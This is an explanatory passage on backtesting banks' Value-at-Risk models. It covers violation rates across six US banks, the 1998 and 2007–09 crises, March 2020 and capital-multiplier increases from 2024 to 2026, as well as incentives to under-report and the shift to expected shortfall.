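| 1 | 569 | 5.7 | 3 | 6 | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 581 | 5.8 | 6 | 6 | 1.74 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 585 | 5.9 | 3 | 13 | 4.41 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 573 | 5.7 | 0 | 4 | 5.22 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 746 | 7.5 | 1 | 12 | 5.62 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 586 | 5.9 | 3 | 2 | 1.72 | 2.40 |
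| All | 3,640 | 36 | 16 | 43 | 3.43 | 1.65 |

Losses exceeded the banks' own forecasts on 0.4 percent of days and the GARCH forecasts on 1.2 percent. The banks' VaR was on average twice as high, but it gave little extra protection against the worst days. Losses beyond VaR, summed over all six banks, totaled 39 standard deviations for the banks' models and 47 for GARCH. A bank using the GARCH model would therefore have held much less capital on average.

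The banks' models did worst when markets became turbulent. Of the 16 violations, 14 occurred between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. These months contain only about a tenth of the days in the sample. Bank 6 had a one-day loss of 14 standard deviations, ten times its average VaR for the period. For four of the five banks with violations, the GARCH forecasts rose by 80 to 250 percent from the previous three months, while the banks' own forecasts changed by −20 to +30 percent.

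The GARCH model still had 20 violations in those three months, when about four would have been correct. Its estimate of a + b briefly reached 1 at some banks and then fell again, which suggests that volatility had jumped to a new level in a way the model could not represent. The study therefore shows that the banks' detailed models were no better than a crude one, which itself did poorly in those months. In *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"* (2001), Simone Manganelli, a European Central Bank economist who discussed the study at a conference, answered the question in its title with "very inaccurate!"

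### Too few violations in calm years

Banks in other countries showed the same caution. Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang studied Canada's six largest commercial banks from 1999 to 2005. They counted two violations in 7,354 trading days, when a correct 1 percent VaR would have produced about 74. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, describe two further studies by Pérignon and Daniel Smith that also found VaR too high. One covered four US banks between 2001 and early 2007, and the other covered five Canadian, European and US banks between 2001 and 2004.

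Fee income explains part of the gap. Banks earn fees and commissions from trading for clients on most days, and the reported results in these studies included that income, but the VaR forecasts did not. In the sample of six US banks, the average daily profit was about 0.6 standard deviations. If all of it came from fees and results were normally distributed, a loss would have to be 2.93 standard deviations below the average to exceed a VaR of 2.33 standard deviations. Violations would then occur on 0.17 percent of days instead of 1 percent.

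When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit from its results, the average violation rate rose to about 1 percent. But the three banks with the highest VaR had almost no additional violations. At the other banks, the adjustment increased the clustering because many of the new violations also fell between August and October 1998.

Many banks also calculated VaR separately for groups of positions, such as currencies and interest rates, and added the figures together. The sum is correct only if every group has its worst days at the same time. Suppose two trading desks each have a VaR of 10 million, and their results are independent and normally distributed. The correct VaR for the two together is 14.1 million, but the bank would report 20 million. It would see a violation about once every 2,000 trading days, or eight years. US rules at the time required banks that combined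 group figures to add them.

Supervisors penalised banks for too many violations but not for too few. Berkowitz and O'Brien, and also Manganelli, give this as a possible reason for banks' cautious forecasts. But the penalty alone can't explain forecasts twice as high as necessary. Ten violations in a year raised the multiplier on VaR from 3 to 4, which increased the capital charge by a third, while doubling VaR doubled the charge. Banks may have wanted to avoid questions from supervisors about their models, or may not have trusted those models. The three banks with the highest VaR had less modelling experience than the others and generally used less sophisticated models.

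### The crisis of 2007 to 2009

O'Brien and Szerszen examined five large US banks' daily records, most of which start in the early 2000s. They date the crisis from June 2007, when the market for mortgage securities began to fail. Three of the banks used plain historical simulation, and a fourth scaled its historical returns to reflect recent volatility. The fifth drew simulated market moves from an estimated distribution. The estimation windows ranged from one to five years and averaged about three. The banks took about a month, on average, to add new market data.

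| | Before June 2007 | Crisis, banks 1, 3 and 5 | Crisis, banks 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | close to 0 at most banks | 2.7 to 4 percent | 10 and 5 percent |
| Average VaR compared with the actual 1 percent quantile | about twice as high | 40 to 70 percent of it | at most 30 percent of it |

Over the whole period, the violation rate at four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1 percent. These banks would therefore have passed a coverage test on the full record, like the pooled VaR in the earlier example, even though almost all their violations occurred in the crisis.

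The forecasts were slow to rise because they depended on long windows. O'Brien and Szerszen found that cycles shorter than 63 trading days, or one quarter, accounted for at least three-quarters of the variation in the size of daily results, while longer cycles accounted for most of the variation in the banks' VaR. At banks 2 and 4, VaR stayed within a narrow range for the whole crisis despite very large losses.

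Slow adjustment also made the banks' forecasts move together. The correlations between the five banks' VaR were much higher in the crisis than before it, but O'Brien and Szerszen found that the common rise took months. Some economists have argued that when VaR rises at many banks at once, the banks all have to sell, which pushes prices down further. The slow rise casts doubt on whether VaR limits caused such selling within a few days.

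O'Brien and Szerszen also fitted several benchmark models to two years of each bank's trading results. Before the crisis, GARCH with normal innovations had an average violation rate of 0.9 percent. During the crisis it had too many violations, but on average it had fewer than the banks' models, and its violations showed little clustering.

Models with fatter tails helped less than the earlier simulations suggest. At banks 1, 3 and 5 they moderately reduced the number of violations. At banks 2 and 4, which had the most extreme losses, the normal model did better than any of them. A Student-t model treats a huge loss partly as a rare draw from the tail, so it raises its volatility estimate less than a normal model does. In a crisis, when one huge loss often precedes others, the normal model's larger increase was more useful.

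However, at banks 1, 3 and 5, the bank's own VaR was generally more correlated with the size of the next day's result than the GARCH forecasts were. The banks' models used that evening's positions, so VaR rose when traders took on more risk. The GARCH forecasts used only past results, and they rose too much after a single large loss. O'Brien and Szerszen suggest combining the two approaches by calculating the returns that a bank's current positions would have earned in the past, as in historical simulation, and fitting a GARCH model to them.

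### March 2020

After the crisis, some banks again went long periods without a violation. Goldman Sachs had none for more than a year after the second quarter of 2016, according to *Goldman suffers first VAR breach since 2016*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net.

The pandemic then caused another cluster of violations. Bank of America had seven in the first quarter of 2020, as Risk.net reports in *Bank of America, BNY Mellon incur VAR breaches*. A correct model would have produced 0.6 on average over 62 trading days, and if violations were independent, the chance of seven or more would be about three in a million. Goldman Sachs had a loss of 266 percent of its VaR in the same quarter. That was still its largest loss relative to VaR when it lost 258 percent of VaR on one day several years later, according to *Goldman chalks up highest VAR breach since pandemic*.

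Bank of America's forecasts took months to reflect the Covid crash and were still rising half a year after it. The bank's 1 percent VaR averaged $34 million in the third quarter of 2019, $81 million in the second quarter of 2020 and $109 million in the third. In *Factoring in Covid turmoil amped Bank of America's VAR in Q3*, Risk.net attributes the last increase to the bank adding the first quarter's market moves to its model.

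### Violations and capital multipliers from 2024 to 2026

US banks still use the older scale for the capital multiplier, which starts at 3 and rises to 3.4 after five violations in 250 days, 3.5 after six and 4 after ten or more. Their filings with the Federal Reserve show how several of them moved up this scale.

JP Morgan had two violations in the fourth quarter of 2024, with losses of $164 million and $67 million, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan, BofA, Morgan Stanley lost $473m on six trading days* (2025). It had more in each of the next two quarters. In the second quarter of 2025, which began just before President Trump announced new tariffs on 2 April, the bank lost a combined $188 million on two violation days. Its multiplier rose to 3.5, which raised the VaR part of its capital charge by a sixth. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*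 describes the increase as a penalty by the Federal Reserve, but people familiar with the bank pointed out that the rules set the multiplier automatically from the number of violations.

Goldman Sachs had two violations in the same quarter, with losses of $153 million and $142 million, even though its trading revenue averaged $119 million a day. It had one more in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to *Goldman tripped up by VAR in Q4*, and three in the first quarter of 2026. Walker (2026) reports in *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches* that the last three pushed the bank's multiplier above 3 for the first time in more than a decade. JP Morgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also had violations that quarter.

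Goldman had six violations over the four quarters, compared with an expected 2.5. A correct model has a 4 percent chance of six or more violations in 250 days. But if six large US banks all had correct models and their violations were independent, the chance that at least one bank reached six in a given year would be about one in five, so one bank with six violations is weak evidence of a bad model. The stronger evidence is that JP Morgan and Goldman both reached six within about a year, and that their violations came in turbulent quarters.

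Banks' VaR forecasts had risen by mid-2026. Average equity VaR at the eight largest US banks totalled $669.9 million in the second quarter, according to *Equity VAR at top US banks hits highest level since 2020*. But violations more than doubled in the volatile third quarter, and Bank of America and Goldman Sachs both received higher capital multipliers, Buttle (2026) reported on 25 November in *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*.

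News reports focus on the banks with the most violations and can hide how cautious the industry is. In the quarter when Goldman lost 258 percent of its VaR, 34 banks had nine violations in total. Correct 1 percent forecasts would have produced about 22.

### The same portfolio at many banks

Banks' reported VaR figures differ partly because their positions differ. To isolate the effect of the models, supervisors have asked many banks to calculate VaR for the same hypothetical portfolios. The Basel Committee published the results of one such exercise in 2013, and the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, now runs a similar exercise every year. In the 2013 exercise, the highest capital requirement for a diversified portfolio was more than twice the lowest. Some of the difference came from supervisors' decisions, such as higher multipliers for certain banks, but much of it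 came from the models.

The earlier comparison of six common models found a similar spread for a single share index. Banks also differ in how they treat missing prices.

These exercises can't show which bank is right, and even close agreement would not show that the forecasts were accurate. All the banks estimate their models from the same market history, so if the past few years were unusually calm, all their forecasts will be too low.

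### Limits of the published record

Intraday trading can prevent violations as well as cause them. A bank that cuts its positions quickly in a falling market can avoid a violation even if its forecast was too low. Since 2013, US rules have required banks to exclude fees and similar income when they compare trading results with Value-at-Risk, so recent violation counts are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

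Banks have some discretion over when they record a gain or loss on assets that rarely trade. If a bank uses this discretion to smooth its results, its largest daily losses look smaller. The GARCH benchmarks may benefit from such smoothing because researchers fit them to the reported results.

The record also contains few independent episodes. The six-bank study covers more than two years, but nearly all its violations occurred in three months. The five-bank study depends on a single crisis, and the banks held many of the same kinds of assets. Studying more banks would add little information about how models perform in a crisis, because each crisis affects all of them at once.

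### The room for under-reporting

A bank's capital charge rises with its VaR, so it also has a reason to report a figure that is too low. Danielsson and Zhou studied how much a bank could under-report while keeping a good chance of staying in the green zone, which allows up to four violations in 250 days. They treat the supervisor's count of violations as an estimate of the bank's VaR with a large margin of error, which the bank can exploit.

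Their formula suggests that a bank with a tail index of 4 could report about 5 percent less than its true VaR and still be as likely to stay in the green zone as a bank with a correct model. This result comes from their approximation, because reporting anything below the true VaR reduces that chance. The table shows how much it falls, using exact binomial probabilities for independent days. The two fat-tailed columns assume that losses beyond the 1 percent quantile follow a power law.

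| Reported VaR | Normal results | Tail index 3 | Tail index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| 10 percent too low | 52% | 74% | 80% |
| 20 percent too low | 11% | 46% | 65% |

The exact figures support Danielsson and Zhou's main concern. With a tail index of 2, a bank that reports a VaR 20 percent too low still stays in the green zone in about two years out of three, because lowering the reported VaR adds relatively few violations when the tail is fat. A bank with normally distributed results would almost always leave the zone. A bank that intends to under-report therefore has an incentive to hold positions with fatter tails, which are also the most likely to cause a ruinous loss.

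Danielsson and Zhou find that banks have less room to under-report if supervisors instead count violations of a 10 percent VaR and allow up to 30 in 250 days. A correct model would then pass 88 percent of the time. If the power law with a tail index of 3 still held at the 10 percent level, a bank reporting a VaR 10 percent too low would pass only about a quarter of the time. But a test at this level provides little information about the extreme losses that capital is meant to cover.

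The banks' records show no clear sign of deliberate under-reporting. VaR was too high in calm years, and the models' slow reaction is enough to explain why it was too low in crises. But a bank could also choose a slow model because it gives a low VaR after a calm period, and the number of violations would not show whether the choice was deliberate.

### From VaR to expected shortfall

After the 2007–09 crisis, the Basel Committee decided to base capital on expected shortfall (ES) at the 2.5 percent level instead of VaR at the 1 percent level. Suppose a bank sells insurance against a market crash and would lose an extra 100 million on the worst 0.5 percent of days. Those days are already violations, so neither the 1 percent VaR nor the number of violations changes. But ES at 2.5 percent rises by 100 × 0.5/2.5, or 20 million, so the bank has to hold more capital. Danielsson and Zhou, who are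 otherwise sceptical of ES, accept that it is harder to manipulate than VaR.

The new rules also require banks to calibrate ES to a past period of market stress, so the capital requirement should fall less in calm years than if it were based only on recent data. But the requirement will be adequate only if that period resembles the next crisis.

ES does not make rare losses easier to estimate, and for most shares it is less precise than the 1 percent VaR. In O'Brien and Szerszen's data, ES estimates from a GARCH model with an extreme value tail were reasonably close to the banks' average losses on violation days before the crisis, but during the crisis they were too low. Estimates from different methods also differed much more during the crisis, especially for the two banks with the largest losses.

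Supervisors still backtest VaR because ES is harder to check. In the insurance example, the bank's model could leave out the insurance losses entirely without changing the number of violations in the backtest, and the bank would then hold too little capital.

As of the end of 2026, Canada and Japan have applied the new rules since 2024, and the EU has postponed its start date to January 2027. The UK has set January 2027 for most of its new capital rules but January 2028 for banks' internal models of market risk.

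In March 2026, US regulators proposed rules to implement the remaining Basel standards for the largest banks, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*. Kitco's *Wall St banks turn on each other as capital fight nears endgame* (2026) reports that banks were still arguing in late August over a related proposal to change the capital surcharge on the largest of them. The multipliers that Bank of America and Goldman Sachs received after the third quarter still apply to VaR.
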